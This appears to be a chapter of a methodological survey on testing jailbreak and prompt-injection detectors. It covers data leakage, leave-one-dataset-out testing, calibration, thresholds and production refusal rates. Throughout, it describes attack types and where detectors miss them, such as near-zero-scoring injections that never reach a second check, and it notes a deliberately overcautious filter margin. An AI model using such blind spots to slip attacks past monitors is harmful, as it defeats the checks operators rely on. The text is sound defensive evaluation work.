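The tester should first run each attack several times with the detector off to check that it succeeds. Antivirus testing standards have a comparable rule for malware samples. The tester should also send the plain request without the jailbreak, since the jailbreak adds nothing if the model answers anyway. If the detector will protect a particular model, the tester should run these checks on that model. For a detector on general sale, it makes sense to try several current models and keep any attack that works on at least one.

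Piet and colleagues devised a check for live traffic that would also work for collected templates. Their software removes the harmful request from a suspected jailbreak and inserts ten others, each from a different category of harm. It accepts the template as a reusable jailbreak if the answers show at least five kinds of harm. A prompt that works only for its original request fails this test, so the tester would have to check such prompts separately.

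Discarded attacks belong in the report too. When a transformation produced an invalid or incomplete prompt, Maple and colleagues replaced it with a prompt from another attack in the same category. This keeps the categories balanced, but readers need to know how often it happened. Attacks that were once valid but no longer work can stay in the regression test without counting toward the headline recall.

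Next, the tester should group variants of the same template or technique, because a detector tends to catch or miss them together. With $n$ prompts in groups of $m$, the effective number of independent prompts is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the results for two variants in one group. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the detector always catches or misses the whole group. Suppose a set has 1,000 prompts, made from 20 templates with 50 variants each, and $\rho$ is 0.5. The set is then worth about 39 independent prompts. At a recall of 60%, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, not the 3 that a calculation based on 1,000 prompts would give.

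A simple way to get a realistic interval is to resample whole groups of prompts many times and measure how much recall varies. Young resampled individual prompts, so the published interval for Qwen3Guard, 83.4% to 87.1%, is probably too narrow. It also applies only to the same mix of published and new prompts.

The maker should then report recall separately for each category, with the number of attacks and a confidence interval. Small categories support only weak claims, because a detector that catches ten attacks out of ten could still have a true recall of about 70%. Several of Young's categories have only ten prompts. If the maker also wants a single overall figure, they should state the weight of each category and the reason for it.

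Finally, the tester should record when they collected the attacks and when the attacks last worked, along with the versions of the detector and the main model and any template. One entry might read: "The detector flagged 41 of 60 role-play templates, or 68% (95% interval 56–79%). We collected the templates from January to June 2026 and validated them on model X on 1 July. We dropped 14 others that failed with the detector off."

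## Overlap between tuning data and test data

If test prompts resemble the data that developers used to train a detector, choose its settings or set its threshold, the test will overstate how well the detector handles other attacks. This overlap may be why the best guard in Young's study did so much worse on new prompts. Deleting exact duplicates removes only the most obvious overlap.

### What the two sets can share

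| Shared by tuning and test data | Example |
|---|---|
| Identical prompts | Two public collections contain the same jailbreak |
| Near-copies and templates | One role-play script carries two different requests |
| The dataset | A developer trains on a random 80% of a collection and tests on the rest |
| The generator | One program, or one pool of user conversations, supplied both collections |
| The test set itself | A developer tries several thresholds on the test set and reports the best result |

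Even a single dataset can contain many near-copies. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that more than 45% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench were near-identical to another request in the dataset, and more than 11% were almost exact copies. If a developer trains on a random 80% of such a dataset and tests on the rest, a test prompt with one near-copy has about an 80% chance that the copy is in the training data. In a more extreme case, *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found that all the prompts for one attack in a public test set made the same harmful request and differed mainly in the characters added at the end.

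Tuning data and test data can also overlap without sharing any attack text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 prompt injection detectors, including PIGuard, whose training data is public. That data includes 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, a benchmark that plants instructions in emails, tables and code. BIPIA splits its attacks into a training half and a test half, and none of the test-half attacks appear in PIGuard's training data. At a false positive rate of 1%, PIGuard still caught 95.1% of the test-half attacks, slightly less than the 97.9% it caught across both halves. It caught only 2.1% of the attacks in AgentDojo, another benchmark, at that rate.

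The same generator produces both halves of BIPIA and inserts them into the same kinds of document. PIGuard's training data also contains 31% of BIPIA's clean emails. Training on these may have taught PIGuard to give such emails low scores, which would allow a lower threshold and so higher recall. Liu notes that a 2025 comparison by the company Mozilla.ai concluded from BIPIA's email and table tasks that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively.

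Shared attack text, on the other hand, may not help a detector much. PIGuard's training data contains 53 of the 62 attack instructions from another benchmark, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. Liu planted all 62 in product names in a simulated shop. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with instructions it had trained on and 55.8% of those with the other nine. Nine instructions is a small sample, but there is no sign that training on the same words helped. Horizon-Labs' detector, which did best on both agent benchmarks, had no text in common with either, according to Liu's search. However, Horizon-Labs had trained it on the same form of input, documents and tool outputs with planted instructions. A search for matching text alone would have flagged InjecAgent but not the test half of BIPIA.

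A shared source does not always affect test scores much. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) trained detectors on WildGuardMix and tested them on WildJailbreak, though both datasets draw on the WildChat conversations. F1, which combines precision and recall, fell by only 2 to 3 points on the 412 test prompts least like the training data. But those prompts still come from WildJailbreak, so the comparison doesn't measure how the detectors would perform on a dataset with a different origin.

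Developers can also fit a detector to a test set without training on it, by keeping the best of several runs. Tehabsim and colleagues reran MTK, which compares the main model's activations for a prompt with those for stored examples, using 50 random seeds. The seed determines both the stored examples and the attacks in the test. The seeds that MTK's makers released ranked first for three main models and second for a fourth. Seeds picked at random would have had about a one in 400,000 chance of ranking in the top two for all four. Tehabsim and colleagues do not infer why the makers chose those seeds. The average AUC varied little between seeds, but recall on particular attacks varied a lot. With Mistral as the main model, MTK caught every prompt of the single-request attack when run with the released seed, compared with a median of 30% over the 50 seeds.

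Tuning a detector's threshold on the test data raises the same problem. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, evaluate their own company's detector on 16 public datasets. For some comparisons, they adjusted its threshold on each dataset to match a competitor's false positive rate, then scored it on the same prompts. They acknowledge that this slightly overstates the result. Their headline figure uses one threshold for all 16 datasets, which leaves much less room to fit the threshold to the test data. However, they appear to have chosen that threshold using the same predictions they report.

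Threshold data should also differ from training data in kind, not just in wording. MTK's stored harmless examples include prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of a separate set of Dolly prompts. MTK then flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the main model, probably in part because the Dolly prompts resembled its stored examples and so scored low.

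### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

In ordinary cross-validation, a developer splits the pooled data at random into several parts, trains on all but one and tests on the remaining part, then repeats this until every part has served as the test. Every dataset is therefore on both sides of the split. A leave-one-dataset-out test trains on all datasets but one and tests on the one left out, repeated for each dataset. For dataset $D_i$ in a collection $\mathcal{D}$, the result is

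$$\text{LODO}_i = \text{Metric}\left(f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i},\ D_i\right)$$

where $f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i}$ is the detector trained on everything except $D_i$, and the metric can be accuracy, recall or AUC.

The method is well established in other areas of machine learning. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied it to probes that detect malicious prompts. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, combined 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract secrets, along with ordinary emails and instructions. One dataset was so small that Fomin merged it with a similar one, leaving 17 rounds of training and testing for each of four main models.

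| Main model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

(The two AUCs for Qwen-3.5-2B actually differ by 16.9 points, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.)

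The fall in AUC from 0.996 to 0.912 means that a random harmless prompt outscores a random attack about once in 11 comparisons instead of once in 250. Some of the fall may be due to how Fomin calculated the AUC. The leave-one-dataset-out figure pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.3 from one may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. This variation also matters in practice, because a working detector usually has to use one threshold for everything it receives.

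The average also hides large differences between datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin compared accuracy on a dataset's official test split, after training on the rest of that dataset, with accuracy when the probe had seen none of it:

| Dataset | Dataset in training | Dataset left out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 points |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 points |
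| SafeGuard (injections and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 points |

The two columns use different samples of each dataset, so the gaps are approximate. Results on a new dataset also depended on the main model. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks, and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Neither result was predictable from cross-validation, where both probes had an AUC above 0.99.

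An earlier study of probes, *False Sense of Security* (2025), found even larger drops in accuracy. Its probes were more than 98% accurate on familiar data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. A 99-point drop means the probe labelled nearly every prompt wrongly, which can easily happen if the new dataset contains only attacks.

A leave-one-dataset-out test can be too easy if another dataset in the collection closely resembles the one left out. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, and they produce similar activations. When Fomin left them out one at a time, average accuracy on the pair was 71.1%, but it was 44.6% when both were missing from the training data. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, leaving out the whole category made a difference of only about one point each. A tester should therefore leave out related datasets together,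 at least as an additional check.

The method also affects how to read comparisons between products. Goehausen and Sousa rank their detector against published results for competitors, but their headline figures come from cross-validation, so the detector had trained on most of each dataset. Competitors that had never trained on those datasets would be at a disadvantage. If the detector behaves like Fomin's probes, its advantage could be 1 to 25 points. Goehausen and Sousa also run a leave-one-dataset-out test, but they use it as a diagnostic rather than for the ranking.

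### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Of the 17 datasets in the leave-one-dataset-out test, six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. In these eleven, any feature that identifies the dataset also identifies the correct label. The Enron collection, for example, consists of harmless company emails, so a probe that learns "text formatted like an Enron email is safe" will classify all of them correctly. It is also likely to pass an injection formatted like an Enron email.

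To find out whether such clues are available, Fomin trained another classifier to predict which dataset a prompt came from. On the raw activations, which the main probes used, it was right 89.1% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing. On activations broken down into many separate features, it was right up to 96.6% of the time.

This shows that the main probes could have used a prompt's source dataset as a clue, but not how much they did. Recognising the dataset also can't explain the whole gap, because the gap is large even on datasets that contain both attacks and harmless prompts. Half the prompts in the jayavibhav dataset are attacks, so recognising the dataset doesn't help a probe classify them, yet accuracy there fell by 25.4 points. Across five mixed datasets, the weighted average gap was 12.5 points. Probes may also learn differences in wording or layout that separate attacks from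 harmless prompts in one dataset but not in others.

Among the 50 most influential features in one probe, Fomin found 14 that lost most of their weight when a particular dataset was missing from the training data, which suggests that they were shortcuts. But removing the shortcuts changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. For this reason too, Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

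Seven attempts to reduce the gap also failed. The changes below are to the overall leave-one-dataset-out result.

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Penalise the detector for revealing the dataset during training | +0.4 points, unstable |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 points |
| Give small datasets more weight (two versions) | −1.0 and −0.5 points |
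| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 points |
| Balance attacks and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 points |
| Remove the apparent shortcuts (on Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 points |

The second remedy, removing the directions that identify the dataset, had large effects on individual datasets. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one set of injections in emails and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that identify the dataset must also carry some information about whether a prompt is an attack. Fomin did not try every setting, so a better-tuned version of one of these methods might still work.

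In *Prompted to Discriminate*, a follow-up with 13 benchmarks and three models, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after each prompt asking the main model to classify that prompt, and read the activations at the end of the instruction. This raised the average leave-one-dataset-out AUC by up to about 4 points, though they do not claim to have closed the gap. On Llama-3.1-8B, asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked almost as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign" (3.6 points against 3.8).

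A developer who knows where a detector will run can instead train it on inputs like those it will receive there, as Horizon-Labs did, but this may do little for other kinds of input. Horizon-Labs' detector caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo but only 37.7% of those in BIPIA.

### Confidence when the attacks change

When the attacks change, a detector's scores may not show that it is failing. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested ProtectAI's injection detector and both sizes of Llama Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in the deepset collection, then kept it fixed for other kinds of attack. The detectors missed between 1% and 14% of jailbreaks, but between 69% and 97% of "hijack" injections, which are instructions planted in a document to change the form of the model's answer, for example by putting it in a cipher or another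 language.

For every kind of attack, the ones the detectors missed had an average score of about 0.01 or less. Biswas points out that this is partly because of the thresholds. The larger Prompt Guard flagged anything above about 0.004, so any attack it missed scored below that. But most missed attacks scored well below the threshold, and many of them still worked. Against one target model, 38% of the injections that ProtectAI's detector missed succeeded, compared with 46% of those it caught. For the larger Prompt Guard, the figures were 44% and 37%.

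Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, can hide this problem. It groups prompts by score, compares each group's average score with its actual share of attacks, and averages the differences. The larger Prompt Guard had an error of only 0.062 on documents with harmful planted instructions, but a detector that gave every input a score of zero would have had an error of 0.072, because only 60 of the 838 inputs were attacks.

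The error on the attacks alone was 0.907, so their average score was only about 0.09. Biswas recommends reporting this figure too. It is useful, but it doesn't measure calibration in the ordinary sense. A detector that gave every input a score of 0.072 would be perfectly calibrated on this mix and still have an error of 0.928 on the attacks.

A detector can still catch attacks that it scores low if its threshold is low enough. At its very low threshold, the larger Prompt Guard caught 78% of those 60 attacks, though it also flagged 14.5% of the harmless documents. Low scores are more dangerous if an operator reads a score of 0.01 as a 1% chance of attack. They are also more dangerous if only middling scores go to a second check, as in the system that combined a probe with a Gemini judge, because an attack that scores near zero would never reach that check. A tester should therefore look at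 the scores of the missed attacks as well as their number.

Biswas took the fixed threshold and a search for near-duplicates from Goehausen and Sousa. The search covered three of the collections and found no near-duplicates shared between them, so shared prompts don't explain the differences among those three.

### Checks when retraining is possible

The easiest check is to compute a hash, a short fingerprint of a text, for every tuning and test prompt and look for matches. The tester should first standardise capital letters and spacing, because a single extra space changes the hash. Hashes of whole prompts miss an attack that someone has pasted into a longer document, so Liu searched PIGuard's training data for the first 80 characters of each BIPIA attack.

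Duplicates can distort a leave-one-dataset-out test too, because leaving out one dataset does not remove copies of its prompts from the others. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts had an exact copy in another dataset, though all of these were harmless prompts. Testers should delete duplicates before leaving any dataset out.

The next step is to search for near-copies. Goehausen and Sousa break each prompt into overlapping five-character sequences and compare the two sets of sequences, $A$ and $B$, using the Jaccard similarity:

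$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The similarity of two prompts is the number of text sequences they share, divided by the number that appear in either. Goehausen and Sousa treat prompts as near-duplicates at a similarity of about 0.8 or more, and use a fast approximation called MinHash to avoid comparing every pair. If two prompts share a 900-character template and each adds its own 100-character request, their similarity is roughly 900/1,100, or 0.82, so the search links them. With a 300-character template, the similarity is about 0.6, and the search misses them. It will also miss translations and thorough paraphrases.

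Embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, can catch some of these. *StepGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail for agents, uses them to find the training example most similar to each test example. At least 99.7% of the test instructions had no training instruction with a similarity of 0.90 or higher. Similarity rose when the comparison included descriptions of the agent's tools, so the developers also trained a version on filtered data. It did no worse overall.

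Embedding similarity has no standard cut-off, so it helps to compare a dataset with another at the same threshold. Golchin and Wetter compared AdvBench with school mathematics problems. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, nearly 94% of the mathematics problems were unique, but only about 11% of the AdvBench requests were.

The tester should put each group of near-copies entirely on one side of the split and train again. If the score falls compared with a random split, the near-copies were probably inflating it. If it doesn't fall, the detector may still depend on features of the datasets, so the next step is the leave-one-dataset-out test. Fomin suggests first training a classifier to predict the source dataset, to see how easy the datasets are to tell apart.

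The report should give the leave-one-dataset-out result for each dataset, ideally as recall at a stated false positive rate, because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them. It should also state that the test evaluates the training method rather than the finished detector, because each round trains a separate detector and the maker will probably release one trained on all the data. The test needs more compute as the number of datasets grows. Running 17 rounds takes little time with a simple probe but could take a great deal of compute with a large language model.

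### Closed products, new prompts and private sets

A buyer usually can't retrain a commercial detector or inspect its training data. Even among the 15 downloadable detectors Liu tested, only two came with enough information for an audit. A detector's maker may not know everything it was trained on either, because many detectors start from a language model that someone else trained on text from the web. Goehausen and Sousa think well-known injection datasets are almost certainly in the training data of any such model.

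The buyer can instead test the detector on prompts written after its release. Liu made a similar comparison of dates for a general-purpose Llama model used as a judge. The model's training data ended six months before AgentDojo came out, so it could not have memorised the 55.3% of AgentDojo injections it caught. For a hosted product, the tester needs the date of the version under test, because a vendor may retrain the detector without changing its name.

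A recent prompt may not be new in substance, since people often reuse old templates. The tester should run the near-duplicate search against public collections and remove any matches. If recall is lower on the new prompts than on old ones of similar style and difficulty, memorisation is a likely explanation.

Some testers keep their new prompts private so that developers can't train on them. The tester can then use the same set for several products. However, testing a hosted detector means sending the prompts to its vendor, who may be able to store them. The tester should get the vendor to agree not to store them, or assume that the prompts are no longer secret from that vendor.

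Private sets make results much harder to reproduce. Outsiders can't rerun the test on another detector, look for near-copies or check doubtful labels like those in Young's study. Private sets are least convincing when they belong to the vendor. Goehausen and Sousa, whose product competes with Lakera Guard, say its advertised false positive rate of 0.1% to 0.2% comes from Lakera's internal benchmark, with settings tuned for each customer. They had to rely on other people's measurements on public datasets.

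A tester can make results from a private test set easier to check without publishing the whole set. Publishing a hash of the test file before the test lets others confirm later that nobody changed it. The tester can also release a random sample of the prompts with their labels, let an independent group rerun the test, and publish the full set once it is no longer in use. Reporting results on a public set as well gives readers at least one result they can check themselves.

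### Fixed data and opponents

None of these checks involves an attacker who adapts to the detector. Fomin states that leave-one-dataset-out testing does not measure resistance to such attackers, and that a detector with a small gap may still be vulnerable to them.

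## False positives and the choice of threshold

A filter that blocks every prompt catches every attack, so recall is uninformative without a false positive rate. Fomin's main experiments tested probes on datasets that were not in their training data. Fomin also ran two downloadable injection detectors, one from deepset and one from ProtectAI, on the same collection.

| Prompts | Flagged by deepset's detector | Flagged by ProtectAI's detector |
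|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 96.6% | 73.6% |
| Indirect injections | over 99.9% | 8.0% |
| Attempts to extract a password | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Harmless prompts | 82.4% | 4.2% |

On recall alone, deepset's detector looks far better. But it also flagged 82.4% of the harmless prompts, and a filter that flagged prompts at random at that rate would catch 82.4% of the attacks. The format may be partly to blame. Fomin turned conversations into plain text with a label for each speaker, which may have made harmless ones look like injections. ProtectAI's detector has a much lower false positive rate, but on indirect injections it barely beats chance, at 8.0% against 4.2%. (Its 0% on harmful requests is no fault in a detector built to find injections.)

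Both detectors scored perfectly on password extraction, but none of the prompts in that group is harmless. Every prompt also comes with the same instructions, which give the model a secret password and forbid it to reveal the password. The detectors may be flagging anything that contains those instructions. A tester could check this by adding the instructions to ordinary questions and seeing whether the detectors flag them too.

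A language model that answers only yes or no has no threshold, but rewording its instructions can have an effect similar to adjusting one. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four sets of instructions and ran each on 10,054 prompts, a mix of indirect injections and harmless text.

| Instructions to the judge | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a verdict | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mention of indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
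| Three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Role of a "security analyst" | 93.0% | 18.9% |

A maker could truthfully report a recall of 11% or 93% for the same model. Mentioning indirect injection worked better than the plain request, because it doubled recall and reduced false positives. The security analyst role is harder to compare with the worked examples, because it caught twice as many injections but raised more than five times as many false alarms. It also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails, so even perfect recall on emails would be weak evidence that it can tell injections from harmless messages.

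### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 100 are attacks. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 95 of the attacks. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or about 10,000, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. In general,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

where $r$ is the recall, $f$ the false positive rate, and $\pi$ the base rate, the share of all requests that are attacks.

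| False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Each row describes a better detector than the one above, since recall stays at 95%. Raising the threshold of a single detector would usually lower its recall along with its false positive rate. Better recall would barely improve precision here. At a 1% false positive rate, catching all 100 attacks instead of 95 would only raise precision from 0.94% to 0.99%.

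In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Stefan Axelsson argued that the false alarm rate is the factor that limits an intrusion detector. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare real attacks are. Axelsson imagined a system that logs a million events a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught all 20 could raise only ten false alarms a day, or one per 100,000 events.

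How much low precision matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person needs two minutes to check each one, the 10,094 alarms in the first row take about 340 hours. If the software refuses every flagged request, about 10,000 legitimate requests fail. But if an alarm only triggers a second, more accurate check, a false alarm just uses some extra computation. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, a probe flagged about 5.5% of traffic, too much to refuse outright, and sent it to a second classifier. The two together refused only 0.05% of traffic.

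An operator choosing between two thresholds can compare the extra attacks caught with the extra false alarms. Suppose a detector has 80% recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% and 95% recall at 1%. Applied to the example above, the lower threshold catches 15 more attacks and adds about 9,000 false alarms, or 600 for each extra attack. A service worried about biological weapons may accept that trade when a shop's help desk would not, so two operators can reasonably run the same detector at different thresholds.

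Counting alarms per account can also help. If false alarms were independent and occurred in 0.1% of harmless requests, fewer than one in 6,000 users would set off three alarms in 100 requests, while a persistent attacker would often do so. But false alarms are not independent. A toxicologist may set off the filter every day and would then look like an attacker.

### Choosing the harmless prompts

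A false positive rate depends on which harmless prompts are tested, just as recall depends on which attacks are tested. At a single threshold, Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B flagged 0.4% of the instructions in Dolly but 17.4% of the Enron emails. Three other harmless collections fell in between, at 2.0%, 4.9% and 7.6%. The overall rate was 6.8%, and it would have been higher with a larger share of emails.

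Ordinary traffic is the best guide to how often a filter will flag harmless prompts. Operators can sample their own traffic, and outsiders can use a public collection such as WildChat. Real traffic contains some attacks, but testers only need to read the flagged prompts to find the false positives. If nobody reads them, the share of traffic flagged is still a rough upper limit on the false positive rate, as long as attacks are rare.

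Traffic contains few of the prompts that filters most often misclassify, so a tester also needs benign prompts with the words or forms typical of attacks. XSTest has 250 safe prompts of this kind, including a question about how to kill a Python process. OR-Bench is a much larger set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Language models wrote and checked its prompts, so a tester should read the flagged ones before counting them as errors. Both sets suit filters for harmful content. NotInject is for injection detectors, and Biswas describes it as 339 harmless prompts containing words that often appear in injections.

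A high false positive rate on hard prompts shows where a filter fails, but not how often users will notice. Suppose hard prompts make up 1% of traffic, and a filter flags 20% of them and 0.1% of everything else. Its overall false positive rate is then about 0.3%, and two-thirds of its false alarms come from the hard prompts. The tester should report the two rates separately.

The most relevant hard prompts may come from the operator's own field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the first paper on Anthropic's system, tested filters for chemical weapons on harmless chemistry questions from WildChat and two academic benchmarks. The filters increased refusals more on these questions than on general traffic.

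If a detector will scan retrieved documents, the harmless data should include emails, web pages and tool outputs. Many of these contain legitimate instructions, such as a request to forward an invoice by Friday. The cleanest comparison uses the same documents with and without a planted attack, as Biswas did with 778 emails and tables from BIPIA.

### Low rates from permissive filters

A filter that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero, so the false positive rate and recall are only informative together. In *HE-Guardrail*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three guardrails on encrypted prompts, so that a server could block a request without reading it. Llama Guard classifies the prompt itself, while GradSafe and JBShield use the main model's internal computations. The harmless prompts were 1,000 from OR-Bench and 805 ordinary instructions. The intervals below are calculated from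 the counts.

| Guardrail | Harmless prompts flagged (of 1,805) | False positive rate (95% interval) | Attacks let through | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100% | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard | 33 | 1.8% (1.3–2.6%) | 38.7% | 7.1% |
| GradSafe | 3 | 0.17% (0.03–0.5%) | 62.3% | 10.8% |
| JBShield | 1 | 0.06% (0.001–0.3%) | 77.0% | 11.0% |

JBShield flagged only one harmless prompt, but it did not protect this model. The attack success rate was the same with and without it for all six kinds of attack, so the attacks it blocked would have failed anyway. Min and colleagues attribute the low false positive rates of JBShield and GradSafe to permissive rules.

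The difference between one false alarm and three is also too small to rank those two guardrails, as their overlapping intervals suggest. Encryption adds some noise too. The encrypted guardrails matched the verdicts of the ordinary versions 99.7% of the time, and the 0.3% disagreement is larger than either false positive rate.

Llama Guard is not clearly a better detector than JBShield, because each guardrail ran at a different operating point. Llama Guard blocks a prompt if it assigns "unsafe" a higher probability than "safe". A tester could raise the required margin until Llama Guard flagged only one of the 1,805 harmless prompts, and then compare its recall with JBShield's 23%.

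Fomin's comparison of the probe with two Meta filters raises the same difficulty:

| Detector | False positive rate | Harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Indirect injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% |
| Llama Guard | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% |
| Probe, threshold 0.9 | 3.7% | 64.7% | 59.5% | 53.1% |
| Probe, threshold 0.5 | 6.8% | 69.7% | 71.2% | 66.7% |

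At a threshold of 0.5, the probe caught more of these three kinds of attack than Prompt Guard 2 did, but it flagged 17 times as many harmless prompts. Prompt Guard 2 caught more of the attempts to extract a password, 100% against 79.2%. We can't tell from these rows alone which detector is better. Fomin also compared them at matched false positive rates, and the probe still caught more indirect injections. Llama Guard and the probe at 0.9 have similar false positive rates, so their rows can be roughly compared directly. Llama Guard was much better on openly harmful requests, which Meta trained it to catch, and the probe was better on the rest.

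### Setting the threshold and counting errors

The tester should first establish how many false alarms the operator can accept, and then find the threshold that meets this limit on harmless prompts that are not used again in the test. Sharma and colleagues did roughly this. They allowed their filters to raise refusals by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, and capped false positives on single-turn WildChat prompts at 5%. Within those limits, they chose the prompt and answer thresholds that together caught the most jailbreaks. They then measured refusals on a fresh sample of real traffic.

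They were less strict with the attacks. The jailbreaks in their reported results appear to come from the dataset they used to choose the thresholds. This probably inflated the result only slightly, because they had only two thresholds to adjust.

Setting a threshold for a low false positive rate requires many harmless prompts. Biswas aimed for a 1% rate using 399 harmless prompts, so only about four scores lay above each threshold. The true rate on other prompts of the same kind could have been between about 0.4% and 2.5%. The tester should therefore measure the rate again on new harmless prompts and report that figure instead of the target.

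A result of zero false alarms also needs an interval. If the true rate is $p$, a detector will flag none of $n$ independent harmless prompts with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Zero false alarms in 3,000 harmless prompts means that the false positive rate is probably below 0.1%. A single false alarm would raise that limit to about 0.16%. Zero false alarms on the 339 prompts in NotInject would mean only that the rate is probably below about 0.9%. Measuring a rate near 0.1% to within 20% takes about 100 false alarms, and so about 100,000 harmless prompts. Near-copies and repeated prompts from one user provide less information than independent prompts, as do variants of one attack.

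To compare detectors, the tester should set each one's threshold on the same harmless prompts, aiming for the same false positive rate, and then run them all on the same attacks. Repeating the comparison at more than one rate, such as 0.1% and 1%, is useful because the ranking may change. The detectors' false positive rates will diverge on new harmless prompts, so the tester should report each detector's measured rate, along with the number of harmless prompts flagged and the number tested.

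If a judge has no adjustable threshold, it can still be compared fairly with a detector that has one, by setting the detector's threshold to match the judge's false positive rate. Fomin compared the probe with the judge that had three worked examples, at that judge's false positive rate of 3.5%. The probe caught 68.2% of the indirect injections and the judge caught 46.0%.

After that, the threshold should stay the same in every attack test. If the maker lowers it to stop a new attack, the old false positive rate no longer applies.

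### Refusal rates in production

In two papers, from January 2025 and January 2026, Anthropic published unusually detailed figures on how often its filters refuse real traffic.

| System | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|
| 2025, prototype attacked by red teamers | about 44% |
| 2025, improved version with the same scope | about 1.74% |
| 2025, chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than with no filter |
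| 2026, rebuilt version of the older design | 0.073% |
| 2026, single exchange classifier | 0.038% |
| 2026, two-stage system without a probe | 0.036% |
| 2026, final system with a probe | 0.050% |

The abstract of the 2025 paper reports strong resistance to human attackers and an increase in refusals of only 0.38 points, but these results come from different systems. The people hired to find jailbreaks attacked a prototype that refused nearly half of ordinary traffic. The version with the small increase covered only chemical weapons and underwent automated tests. Sharma and colleagues explain this in the paper and call the prototype's refusal rate impractical. The 0.38-point increase amounts to 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

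Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Their own rebuilt version of the older design, which had a rate of 0.073%, is a fairer comparison. The final system refused about a third less than the rebuilt version, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final system. The rebuilt version's rate was probably so low because Cunningham and colleagues set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a stricter limit than those of 2025. The topics and traffic also differed from those in 2025.

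The 0.05% figure comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, when the filter recorded verdicts without acting on them. Some of the flagged requests may have been real attacks, so the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%. In an earlier test, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, so the rate is probably higher for scientists.

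When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that the model's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so this figure is not comparable with the 0.05% of requests. If sessions averaged 20 requests and the triggers were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. A false alarm also disrupts the user less than before, because a less capable model answers instead.

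Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's cybersecurity filters overcautious. They block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and this margin was larger than for any earlier model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). After Amazon researchers found a way past the filters, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests, but Anthropic does not say how many more.

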